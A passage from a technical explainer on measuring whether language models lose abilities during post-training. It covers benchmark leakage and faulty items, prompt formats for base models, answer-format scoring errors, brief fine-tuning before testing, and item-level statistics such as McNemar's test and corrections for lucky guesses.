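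In June 2026, for example, Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the benchmark. The corrections raised scores across the board, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. An earlier model's score on the old version and a later model's score on the new one would therefore differ even if the models were equally good, and the increase could hide a real loss of ability. Epoch AI rescored some earlier models on the corrected problems. Without an old model's weights or some other access to it, scores from the two versions have to be kept separate.

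### How a fixed set decays

A test set can become less useful even if nobody changes it. One cause is leakage, where test items or their answers get into the training data. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects, was for a time the standard test of how well models write code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Google's model reproduced details of one task's description and solution when given only the task's identification code.

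How leaked test items affect a before-and-after comparison depends on when they entered the training data. If they entered between the two checkpoints, memorised answers raise the later score and can hide a loss. If they entered before the earlier checkpoint, the baseline is too high. Later training may then make the model forget some memorised answers without harming the underlying skill, and the drop in score looks like a lost ability. OpenAI advises anyone who publishes a test to protect it with a password, and advises developers to filter out documents that contain a canary string, a unique piece of text that identifies test material.

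Test items can also be faulty. OpenAI had experienced programmers examine 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the automatic checks rejected correct solutions because they required details that the task description did not mention, such as a particular function name. A model will usually fail such an item at both checkpoints, so the evaluator will record the ability as missing when the model may well have it.

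OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the replacement's tasks are broken too. Some have the opposite fault, with checks so incomplete that a partial solution passes. Such a task can be counted as kept even though the model has lost part of what it requires.

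Auditing only the items that the later model failed can bias the comparison. Evaluators will find the checks that wrongly rejected that model's answers but miss those that wrongly rejected the earlier model's, so the measured loss will be too small. They should examine failures from both checkpoints without knowing which checkpoint produced each one, and apply every correction to both.

Even sound test items can hide a loss when the earlier checkpoint scores near the bottom or top of the scale. If it scored 4%, the test can show a loss of at most four points, however much the model forgets. Easy items miss partial losses. A model that could once add six-digit numbers and now manages only two-digit ones will score 100% on a test of two-digit sums both before and after training. Each area should therefore include items of varying difficulty, and they should be tried on the earlier checkpoint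 before training to check that its score has room to rise or fall.

Tests that were once hard enough often become too easy. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 benchmarks and rated 29 as highly saturated, meaning that the scores of the five best models were too close to tell the models apart. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the rating compares the gap between the models with a margin of error that shrinks as the number of items grows. Keeping the test items private made no clear difference, but only four benchmarks had private items.

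Developers then often drop the old tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no MMLU or MATH-500 results for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic gave none for Claude Opus 5, although both tests were once standard. Outsiders who have only published scores can no longer track those abilities across releases. A developer can keep running an old test internally even if it no longer reveals much about the best models, because a sudden drop on an easy test is still informative.

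### Fixed items, fresh items and a private reserve

Some benchmarks avoid leakage by regularly replacing their items. LiveBench, for example, draws on recent material and has objectively correct answers, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). But new items may be harder or easier than the old ones. If a model scored 70% on last year's items and 62% on this year's, it may have lost some ability or just faced a harder test.

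This objection does not apply if the evaluator still has the earlier checkpoint, because both models can take the new test. New items are then often better than old ones, especially if they were written after both models finished training. They can also cover areas that nobody thought of before. The evaluator should still choose them without looking at the later model's failures, for the reason given at the start of this section. If only the earlier model's scores are left, the later model has to be tested on the original items.

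A private reserve has some of the advantages of both approaches. Before training, the evaluator writes a pool of test items and randomly splits those in each area into an open part and a secret part. The evaluator then runs the earlier checkpoint on both parts at the same time, under the same settings, and saves its replies. During training, the developers use only the open part to check their progress. After training, the evaluator runs the later checkpoint on both parts.

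Suppose the results are as follows.

| Part of the test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open items | 70% | 72% | +2 points |
| Private reserve | 70% | 61% | −9 points |

The open items alone would suggest a small gain. Since the two parts were equally hard for the earlier checkpoint, the 11-point difference probably comes from leakage, or from developers who adjusted the training until the open score looked good. The nine-point fall in the reserve score is the better estimate of how the ability changed, provided the reserve is large enough that chance cannot easily explain the fall. If the evaluator had not scored the reserve beforehand, its score of 61% might only have meant that the private items were harder.

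Developers must not have access to the private test items. Sending the items to a company's online model gives the company a copy, so an outside evaluator needs either the model's weights or a firm agreement that the company will not store the questions or train on them. Once developers learn which private items a model failed and change the training in response, those items should be grouped with the open ones, and the evaluator needs new private items for the next comparison.

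## Getting a fair score from the earlier model

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, so a base model may continue a question instead of answering it. Given "Which planet is closest to the Sun?", it may write "Which planet is the largest?", because school worksheets often list questions one after another. A grader marks that wrong, although the same model might have completed "The planet closest to the Sun is" with "Mercury". An evaluator who relies on this grade will record the knowledge as missing. Later training that only teaches the model to answer questions will then appear to have created that knowledge. A baseline that is too low can also hide the loss of abilities the earlier model had.

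The wrong prompt can reduce a capable base model's score to zero. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four ways of giving the MATH-500 problems to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics.

| Prompt | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| A description of a conversation in which an assistant puts its reasoning and its answer inside tags | 0.0% |
| Conversation markers and an instruction to reason step by step and put the answer in a box | 50.6% |
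| Four worked examples before the problem | 61.6% |
| The problem alone | 69.0% |

The weights were the same each time. A developer who used only the tagged conversation could report a gain of 69 points from reinforcement learning, even if the final model were no better at mathematics than the base model. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining text included questions followed directly by their answers, which would explain why the bare problem worked best. The Llama and DeepSeek base models in the study answered questions more often with the tagged conversation than without it, so no single prompt was best for every base model.

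### One question in four forms

Evaluators mostly use four forms of question. The table shows the same question in each.

| Form | What the model receives | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | "Answer this question. Which planet is closest to the Sun?" | The model writes "Mercury" |
| Worked examples | "Question: Which ocean is the largest? Answer: the Pacific. Question: How many legs does a spider have? Answer: eight. Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun? Answer:" | The model writes "Mercury" |
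| Choosing a letter | "Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun? A. Venus B. Mercury C. Mars D. Earth. Answer:" | "B" is the most probable of the four letters |
| Likelihood of full answers | "Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun? Answer:" | "Mercury" is the most probable of the four names |

The evaluator compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options, either as letters or as full answers, so the model cannot give an off-topic reply. Evaluators can also put worked examples before the question in either form.

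The probability of a full answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. In logarithms, the score of an answer *a* to a question *q* is

ℓ(*a*) = Σ log P(token *j* of *a* | *q*, earlier tokens of *a*).

Every additional token lowers this score. If each token has a probability of one half, a one-token answer gets 1/2 and a three-token answer gets 1/8, so short answers have an advantage. Evaluators often divide ℓ(*a*) by the number of characters to correct for this. They can also subtract the answer's log-probability when the question is left out, which helps when the right answer is an unusual phrase. Neither correction helps with an option such as "none of the above", because the prompt doesn't include the other options.

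### What works for small and large models

Worked examples help base models of different sizes. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models of two billion parameters on 80 tasks in four languages. They judged each way of testing by how steadily scores rose during training, how far they exceeded chance, and how consistently they ranked the models. By those standards, giving five worked examples was better than giving none in 70% of comparisons. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), three worked examples raised the accuracy of the base model Gemma-2-9B by 20 to 54 percentage points, depending on the source of the questions. But at most 22% of its replies followed the numbered-step layout that the instruction-tuned version used reliably.

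Choosing a letter takes a separate skill, because the model has to connect each answer with its label. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the eight weakest models scored close to chance when choosing letters but better than chance when scored on full answers. The largest model, Llama3-70B, got 93.7% right with letters and 69.0% with full answers.

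The same shift can happen within one training run. OLMo-7B-0424 scored at chance on the letter version of MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens. Its scores on full answers had already risen by then. An evaluator who used only letters would have recorded the knowledge as missing at the early checkpoints, then mistaken the point when the model learned the format for the point when it gained the knowledge.

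More recent results agree with this, though the gap is smaller for larger models. In the tests by Qian and colleagues, full answers won 76% of comparisons among the two-billion-parameter models and letters won 20%. Among three models of seven to nine billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%. Only the Finnish and Norwegian tasks came in both forms, and Qian and colleagues treat the difference between model sizes as suggestive.

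Which form gives the higher score depends on the kind of question as well as the size of the model. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared the two forms on 22 models. Average accuracy on MMLU was 63.6% with letters and 40.1% with full answers. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, it was 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with full answers. Even ten worked examples often failed to make up for the wrong form.

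Testing with an instruction alone can underestimate what even fairly large base models can do. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of the reply and let the model write the rest. When Olmo-3-7B had to begin with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay", its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained by reinforcement learning. Beginning with "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B from 72% to 87%. To find these openings without an answer key, the researchers tried likely ones on 30 training problems and kept the one that led to the most agreement among repeated answers. Other evaluators can do the same without using the test items.

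Reinforcement learning raised the probability of the "Okay" opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B. Much of the apparent gain in ability was therefore a change in how the model started its replies. That may not explain every such gain. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that favouring the base model's own most probable answers did not consistently match the results of reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. Using the trained model's choice of token at about 4% of positions, and the base model's everywhere else, recovered 90.5% of the gain.

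### Finding the answer in the reply

Even with a fair prompt, a model can score too low if the marking program looks for the answer in the wrong place. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) generated replies from base models and from versions that other developers had trained by reinforcement learning, mainly on mathematics, and marked each reply in two ways. Programs copied from public code mostly looked first for an answer inside a box, a formatting command common in mathematics. Lyu's own program also accepted answers in ordinary text.

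On one science question, a base model wrote that the correct answer was B, and the trained model put B in a box. A scoring program that reads only boxed answers marks only the trained model's reply correct. Over four pairs of models and three multiple-choice tests, the average gain from training was 22.5 points when scored with the public programs and 4.0 points when scored with Lyu's. He concludes that 82% of the reported gain was a change of format. When language models read a sample of the replies instead, the figure was 77%.

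A larger pair of models, with 32 billion parameters each, showed almost no such effect, because the base model did use the box when asked. The trained version rarely used the box unless asked, so a program that scored only boxed answers could have made it look worse than it was, and such format errors can be mistaken for forgetting.

Low baselines also appear in well-known papers. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting models' scores in seven popular reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised results for the same models. Most of the papers had underreported the starting scores. In several cases the trained model scored below the properly measured starting model, so a claimed gain may have been a loss. But the comparison used published figures, and better settings might have raised the trained models' scores too. Someone would have to run both models under the better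 settings to find out.

### Identical prompts or the best prompt for each

An evaluator can give both models identical prompts or look for the best prompt for each. Identical prompts measure how the response to a particular request has changed, which matters to people who will make that request. Using the best prompt found for each model measures how much of the ability evaluators could bring out before and after training. Evaluators need this second comparison to call an ability lost or missing.

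| Prompts | Base model | Final model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical plain instruction | 20% | 65% | +45 points |
| Best prompt found for each | 72% | 66% | −6 points |

Post-training made the ability much easier to use and may have removed some of it. Evaluators should report both rows, because the first alone would hide the possible loss and the second alone would hide a large benefit to users.

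Identical prompts can also favour the base model. If both models receive a long series of worked examples, the one trained for conversation may comment on the examples instead of answering the last question. Its lower score would then look like a lost ability.

Some developers already choose the form separately for each model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) follows Gu and colleagues' rule of running most multiple-choice tests with both letters and full answers and keeping the better result. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday physical reasoning in more than 100 languages, sets the form by type of model. It compares the likelihood of full answers for base models and has instruction-tuned models write their answers. That is practical for a public benchmark, but in a comparison before and after post-training, the change of form would affect the measured difference.

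A fair comparison also requires trying the same number of prompts on both models, because trying more prompts raises the best score by luck. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and a model gets half of all questions right with any of them. On a set of 100 questions, the best of the ten will score about 58% on average if the results vary independently. If the evaluator tries ten prompts on the base model and only one on the final model, the final model will seem to have lost about eight points on average, even if its ability hasn't changed.

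To compare the models fairly, the evaluator writes one list of prompts in advance and tries all of them on both models, using practice items that are not in the frozen evaluation set. The evaluator then runs the frozen set with the prompt that worked best for each model in practice. The plan should also specify the scoring method. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian models, identical except for their pretraining data, under two combinations of question form and scoring, and one ranking was largely the reverse of the other.

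### Giving both models the same brief training

Prompts may not make up the difference if only one of the models has practised a kind of task. A stronger remedy is to fine-tune both models briefly on the same examples of the task before testing them. The most thorough evidence for this remedy comes from comparisons of many different models.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They wanted to know why models from after November 2023 did better than older ones that had used the same amount of computation in pretraining. They modelled accuracy *A* as

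*A* = α · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r*,

where *C* is the computation used in pretraining, *c* is the level at which scores begin to rise above chance, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of the newer models after allowing for computation. It was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

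The researchers then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before testing on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing on GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. The older models had improved much more than the newer ones, probably because the newer models' pretraining data already included similar tasks.

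To test the remedy itself, the researchers also fine-tuned a group of older models on the tasks and compared them with the same models without that training. The trained group scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. After both groups received the full fine-tuning, no significant difference remained, so the procedure could cancel out an advantage that the researchers had created on purpose.

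Much of the newer models' original advantage on MMLU came from the question format, because the older models mainly lacked practice at choosing letters. When the researchers scored the likelihood of full answers instead, the newer models had no significant advantage on MMLU, ARC-Challenge or HellaSwag. When the researchers rewrote the last two as letter questions, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag.

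Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately for every benchmark, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. They measured how similarly the benchmarks ranked the models using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Fine-tuning raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks put 88% of pairs of models in the same order on average, up from 76%.

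The study included instruction-tuned versions of many base models, so it is also relevant to comparisons before and after post-training. On one question-answering benchmark, the base model Qwen2.5-14B ranked 2nd and its instruction-tuned version ranked 24th when tested directly. After both received the same fine-tuning, both ranked 4th or better. An evaluator with only the direct results might have concluded that instruction tuning had removed a good deal of knowledge.

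Zhang and colleagues distinguish a model's performance, which is its current score, from its potential, which is its score after the same preparation as the other models. They recommend measuring both. Measuring potential takes more resources and requires suitable training examples, and outsiders can't do it when a company doesn't let them fine-tune its model.

Developers also use brief training to follow a single model's progress. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes fine-tuning successive checkpoints on the same examples. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint from the end of general pretraining scored 35.8% on MATH-500, and the one from the end of mid-training scored 74.1%. But the last checkpoint went through the examples three times and the others twice, so some of the increase may come from the extra pass.

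### Whether brief training teaches the ability

Fine-tuning may teach the ability that the evaluator wants to measure. A model that solves school mathematics problems after training on 600,000 of them may have learned how from those problems. The earlier model would then appear to have had an ability it lacked. If the later model had lost the ability, the same training might restore it and hide the loss.

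*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the opposite view of small amounts of training. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples produced a strong reasoning model, and the paper argues that the examples only taught the model to write out reasoning it could already do. That is plausible for 1,000 examples, but less so for longer training. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a short run mostly taught the answer format, but another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even with lenient marking of format.

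Zhang and colleagues found that how well base models predicted unseen text before fine-tuning was a good guide to their rankings afterward, with an average τ of 0.78. This suggests that fine-tuning brought out differences that already existed. For instruction-tuned models the figure was only 0.51, so the evidence is weaker for the later model in a typical comparison.

An evaluator can reduce the risk in several ways:

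- Fix a small amount of training in advance and test the models at several points along the way. A jump after a few dozen examples suggests that the model has learned the format, while a slow rise over thousands suggests new learning.
- Use examples that teach the form of the task without its content. Before a chemistry test with letters, for instance, the examples can be letter questions about short stories, with each story included in the prompt.
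- Give the same training to a never-trained control, a comparable model that has never had training in the ability. If its score rises as much, the training probably taught the ability.
- Choose the learning rate for each model separately, using practice items. The same rate can suit one model and damage the other.
- Report the scores from before the brief training as well.

Even with these precautions, two models may not benefit equally from brief training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) fine-tuned intermediate checkpoints of three models, using the best learning rate for each checkpoint, and reports that very long pretraining can make a model harder to fine-tune. A later checkpoint may therefore score lower after brief training because it adapts less well, even if it has not lost the ability.

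### Abilities that appeared only after fine-tuning

An early study of checkpoints, *Amuro & Char* (Sun and Dredze, 2024), showed how much a direct test can miss. Sun and Dredze tested checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, using four worked examples. Scores rose early and then levelled off on some tasks, but stayed flat throughout pretraining on three others: MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another; XSum, which asks for a one-sentence summary of a news article; and BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage.

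Sun and Dredze then fine-tuned the checkpoints. On the tasks where scores had stayed flat, fine-tuning raised them at every checkpoint, and on MNLI the later checkpoints did better than the earlier ones. Pretraining had evidently improved something that the direct test did not detect. They concluded that the model had learned useful information about the task but could not express it. More pretraining may instead have made the model quicker to learn a new task, without giving it any ability at that task beforehand. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations, and its checkpoints came from a single small model.

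Later work suggests that the flat scores partly reflected the model's size. In tests by Gu and colleagues, OLMo-1B got 51.3% on BoolQ, close to guessing, but OLMo-7B got 78.7% without any fine-tuning. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that practice can partly make up for a model's small size. Models began to beat chance on MMLU at about the scale of Pythia 6.9B without fine-tuning, but at about the scale of Pythia 410M after 64,000 practice examples.

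A checkpoint from the middle of a pretraining run can score low because its training was unfinished, so a later rise in its score may not come from the additional text it was trained on. *EvoLM* (2025) compared checkpoints taken after 20 and 40 billion tokens of a longer run with models trained for the same number of tokens on a full learning-rate schedule. The intermediate checkpoints consistently did worse, both on general tests and on mathematics after post-training.

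## Comparing the two models item by item

An evaluator who has both checkpoints' answers to the same frozen evaluation set can count the losses instead of estimating a range for them. Take again the model that got 800 of 1,000 items right before post-training and 700 afterward, and suppose that every item is a multiple-choice question with four options. The totals alone allow a loss of anywhere from 100 to 300 items. Pairing the answers might give this table:

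| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 650 | 150 | 800 |
| Wrong before | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The model lost 150 items and gained 50, so its score fell by 100. Its 300 final failures seem to consist of the 150 items it lost and 150 it could never answer. This division is provisional because a right answer may have been a lucky guess, and an answer marked wrong may have been correct but in a format the grader could not parse.

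### Whether the score really fell

In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for comparing two percentages that come from the same people or items. It ignores the 800 items with the same result both times, since they contribute nothing to the difference. If post-training left the model's average ability unchanged, each of the other 200 items would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The test squares the difference between losses and gains and divides it by their sum:

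(150 − 50)² / (150 + 50) = 50.

Without a real change, the result would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time and reach 50 less than once in a billion comparisons, so coin-toss luck cannot explain this fall.

The same table shows how precisely the test measures the fall. If *L* is the share of items lost, *G* the share gained and *n* the number of items, the standard error of the change is

√[(*L* + *G* − (*L* − *G*)²) / *n*] = √[(0.15 + 0.05 − 0.01) / 1,000] ≈ 0.014.

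The fall is therefore 10 points with a standard error of 1.4, which puts the true figure between about 7 and 13 points. Treating the two totals as results from separate tests would give a standard error of 1.9. Pairing is more precise because both checkpoints answer the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference.

This extra precision can determine whether a small change is distinguishable from chance. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) used a version of McNemar's test to check whether methods that make models more efficient also make them less accurate. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept some of its intermediate results in eight bits instead of sixteen, and its accuracy over 25,282 items fell by 0.79 points. Treating the two sets of scores as independent gives a standard error of about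 0.44 points, so the fall could plausibly be chance. Comparing the models item by item gives a standard error of 0.19 points, and two equally good models would show a fall this large only about twice in 100,000 comparisons.

A total over many subjects can hide a loss in one of them, so Kübler and colleagues also compared the largest fall in any subject, relative to its standard error, with the largest falls in simulations where nothing had changed. When they stored the same Llama model's weights in eight bits, the pooled test gave a 21% probability of seeing a fall at least that large by chance, while the test of the largest fall gave 1.4%. The simulations are essential because an evaluator who tests 100 subjects separately at the usual 5% level should expect about five false alarms even if nothing has changed.

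McNemar's test only tests for a net change. In the medical training that Cho and colleagues ran, losses and gains nearly cancelled out, so the test would find almost nothing. That result is equally compatible with a model that forgot some things and learned others and with an unchanged model that answered some questions differently by chance.

### Losses that were lucky guesses

On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random will be right a quarter of the time. If it guesses independently at each checkpoint, it will be right before training and wrong after on 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16 of the items it never had the ability to answer. The table counts these items as losses even though training removed no ability.

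To estimate how many items the model could solve at neither checkpoint, suppose that at each checkpoint it either can solve an item, and gets it right, or picks one of the four options at random. It can then get an item wrong both times only if it could solve it at neither checkpoint, and this happens on about 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 of such items. In the example, 150 items were wrong both times, so the estimate is 150 ÷ (9/16), or about 267.

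Those 267 items should also produce 50 losses and 50 gains by chance. The 50 chance gains account for every gain in the table, so the model learned nothing new. Of the 150 losses, 100 remain. A model that has forgotten an item still guesses it right a quarter of the time, so 100 visible losses mean that it forgot about 133. The whole table then breaks down as follows, with rounded figures:

| What the model knew | Items | Right both times | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Wrong both times |
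|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known throughout | 600 | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forgotten | 133 | 33 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Never known | 267 | 17 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 650 | 150 | 50 | 150 |

Of the 300 final failures, 100 are real losses and 200 are items the model could never answer. The uncorrected table showed 150 of each. A developer who relied on it would overestimate the damage from post-training by half and underestimate the gaps in pretraining.

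For any number of options *k*, the estimate is

real losses = items right then wrong − (items wrong both times) / (*k* − 1).

With 1,000 items, the estimate of 100 has a standard error of about 12, so the true number probably lies between 75 and 125. The calculation also doesn't show which 100 of the 150 items the model really lost. Finding that out takes several attempts at each item.

Teachers who give the same test at the start and end of a course face the same problem. Smith and Wagner (2018) derived equivalent estimates for economics students in *Adjusting for guessing and applying a statistical test to the disaggregation*. Their formulas also give 133 forgotten and 267 never known for this table.

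The estimates depend on the chance of a correct guess, which is one in three if the model can rule out one of the four options. *On Guessing* (Smith and White, 2021) gives the estimates for any probability *p*, and the number of chance losses is *p*/(1 − *p*) times the number of items wrong both times. At one in three, that is 75 losses, and there should be 75 chance gains as well. The model gained only 50 items, so a guessing rate that high fits the example poorly.

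When the guessing rate is uncertain, Smith and White suggest assuming that no student forgot anything and solving for *p*, because forgetting is rare in the classes they have assessed. Cor and Sood (2016), in *Guessing and Forgetting*, likewise assume that people lose no knowledge over short periods. An evaluator testing whether a model forgot something can't assume this. In the example, the assumption would also absurdly imply a guessing rate of one half and a model that learned minus 200 items.

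Guesses at the two checkpoints must also be independent of each other. Smith and Wagner consider this reasonable for students if enough time passes for them to forget their first answers. It is less safe for a model, because the later checkpoint starts from the earlier one's weights and may keep biases such as favoring the letter C. At the extreme, if the two checkpoints give the same answer on every item where both guess, none of those items changes from right to wrong, and all 150 losses are real. With even guessing among the four options, the number of real losses is therefore between 100 and 150, depending on how many guesses the later checkpoint repeats.

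### A correction that removes too little

Harmon and colleagues, whose four outcomes for each item underlie this kind of table, also correct for guessing. Their formula uses only the two total scores. With *b* and *a* as the shares of items right before and after, it subtracts

(1 − *b*)(1 − *a*) / (*k* − 1)

from the share of items lost. In the example this is 0.2 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.02, or 20 items, which leaves 130 losses instead of 100.

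The difference arises only because the calculation above divides the share of items wrong both times by *k* − 1, while the formula divides the product of the two failure rates by *k* − 1. These are equal only if failing an item before training is independent of failing it afterward. In practice, both checkpoints tend to fail the same questions, since a model that didn't know an answer before training often still doesn't know it. In the example, the product of the failure rates corresponds to 60 items wrong both times, but the actual number is 150.

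Harmon and colleagues say they assume that the guesses before and after training are independent. The know-or-guess model assumes this too, but the formula requires the stronger assumption that having to guess before training is unrelated to having to guess after it.

An unchanged model provides a simple check, because a good correction should find no forgetting. Suppose the model scores 80% on each of two runs of the same 1,000 four-option items. It can solve 733 of them and guesses at the other 267, so about 50 go from right to wrong by chance. The formula subtracts only 13 and counts the other 37 as forgotten. The table repeats the check at other levels of accuracy.

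| Accuracy both times | Items never known | Chance losses | Formula subtracts | Falsely reported as forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,000 | 188 | 188 | 0 |
| 50% | 667 | 125 | 83 | 42 |
| 80% | 267 | 50 | 13 | 37 |
| 90% | 133 | 25 | 3 | 22 |

The formula is right for a model that knows nothing, because it guesses on every item both times, and trivially right for one that knows everything. The error is largest at an accuracy of 62.5%, where it is 47 items in 1,000.

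The version published at ICLR 2026 keeps both the formula from the 2025 preprint by Harmon and colleagues and a worked example that does not match it. When accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, the paper gives raw forgetting as 10% and corrected forgetting as about 6%, but the formula subtracts two points, which leaves 8%. Raw forgetting of 10% also requires that the model gained no items. In a test of 1,000 items, 200 would then be wrong both times, and a model that guessed on those would be expected to gain about 67 others by luck.

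Fixing the correction requires no new tests, because the researchers recorded the result for every item. The published averages are enough for a rough version. For liberal arts subjects, which all come from the four-option test MMLU, the paper's tables put the corrected loss from Qwen2.5-7B's instruction tuning at 6.6%. The scores imply that the model failed about 12% of these items both before and after tuning. With four options, chance losses are a third of that, or about four points, but the formula subtracted little more than one. Subtracting four points instead reduces the loss to about 4%.

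### Losses at each stage of training

The error is too small to account for the largest differences the study found between models. Harmon and colleagues tested almost 30 pairs of models on 12 benchmarks according to the main text, or 18 according to an appendix, which they divided into nearly 100 parts. They ran each test with at least three random seeds at a temperature of 0.6, and allowed most models up to 32,768 tokens per item. They gave base models worked examples, and told post-trained models to reason step by step and end with a letter.

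The table gives the published results as shares of all items, averaged over subjects. These results include the formula's correction, so the losses and gains on multiple-choice tests are probably somewhat too high.

| Training | Models | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | 6.4–8.0% | 4.2–6.2% |
| Further pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% | 6.3% |
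| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, 3B to 32B | 6.7–8.5% | 8.2–11.0% |
| Instruction tuning | Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Reasoning training from a base model | QwQ-32B and three DeepSeek-R1 distilled models | 5.4–9.3% | 10.0–15.4% |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1 and LIMO, 7B to 32B | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| The same with much data on mixed subjects | OpenThinker, three versions | 2.9–12.6% | 5.3–9.7% |
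| The same with much data, mainly code | Nemotron code reasoning models, 7B and 14B | 14.9–17.7% | 5.8–6.7% |

Most of these models lost less than 10% of the items, which is less than earlier research on catastrophic forgetting might suggest. Many of those earlier experiments trained a model on one narrow task after another, whereas developers of released models usually mix their data. In this study too, models trained on a narrow subject generally lost more than those trained on a mixture. Losses did not differ systematically between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But the researchers did not train these models themselves, and the models also differ in starting point, subject and amount of data, so the comparison suggests causes without isolating them.

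Larger models often lost less. The s1.1 models, trained on a small set of reasoning examples, lost 7.7% at 7 billion parameters, 5.3% at 14 billion and 3.9% at 32 billion. The paper reports the same pattern for further pretraining on code, but its totals barely support this. From the smallest model to the largest, the losses were 6.8%, 7.6%, 8.0% and 6.4%.

The largest gains were on mathematics problems where the model writes its own answer. QwQ-32B gained 54.8% of these items and lost 1.1%. Some gains elsewhere come from differences in how the models were tested. On MMLU, base models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, while post-trained models could reason first. Reasoning first can also hide losses, because a model may work out an answer it used to remember.

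The largest losses tended to be in the culture category, where Llama-3.1-8B lost 25.3% of the items during instruction tuning. This category contains only two tests, one on whether statements about sport are plausible and one on recommending films, so it is a weak basis for conclusions about cultural knowledge. The sports questions have just two possible answers, which makes lucky guesses more common and the error in the correction larger. The knowledge category is also mixed, since it includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories as well as recalling facts.

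OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter model for mathematics, had the highest total loss at 28.8%. The paper lists it among models trained from instruction-tuned ones, but its starting figures in the table match those of the Llama-3.1-8B base model. The loss is therefore measured from the base model and includes the effects of all training after pretraining, not just the effect of mathematics training on an instruction-tuned model.

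### Right answers in the wrong format

Some of the highest figures are partly due to how the models wrote their answers. Harmon and colleagues read individual replies and found that some coding models answered a general question with a program that stored the right answer in a variable and printed it. The marking software looked for a letter, so it counted the reply as wrong. Heavy training on code can also produce false forgetting when models habitually write a number where the test asks for a letter.

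The prompt had a similar effect. The researchers first gave base models that had trained further on code the same conversation-style instructions as the post-trained models, and found heavy forgetting across many subjects. When the prompt included worked examples, much of this forgetting disappeared. The models had become worse at following a plain instruction but could still supply much of the knowledge that had seemed lost in the first test.

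Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct lost 21.4% of the items, far more than the other models that went through reasoning training from a base model. According to the researchers, this was mainly because it often didn't follow the prompt, and some replies contained random text in several languages. These are real faults that a user would notice, but they are poor evidence that the model forgot history or biology.

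To measure the effect of format, Harmon and colleagues had another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, look for the answer in each reply. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct then stood out less, but the overall pattern stayed the same. However, the prompt for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct included the correct answer, so it may have credited replies that mentioned the right option without choosing it.

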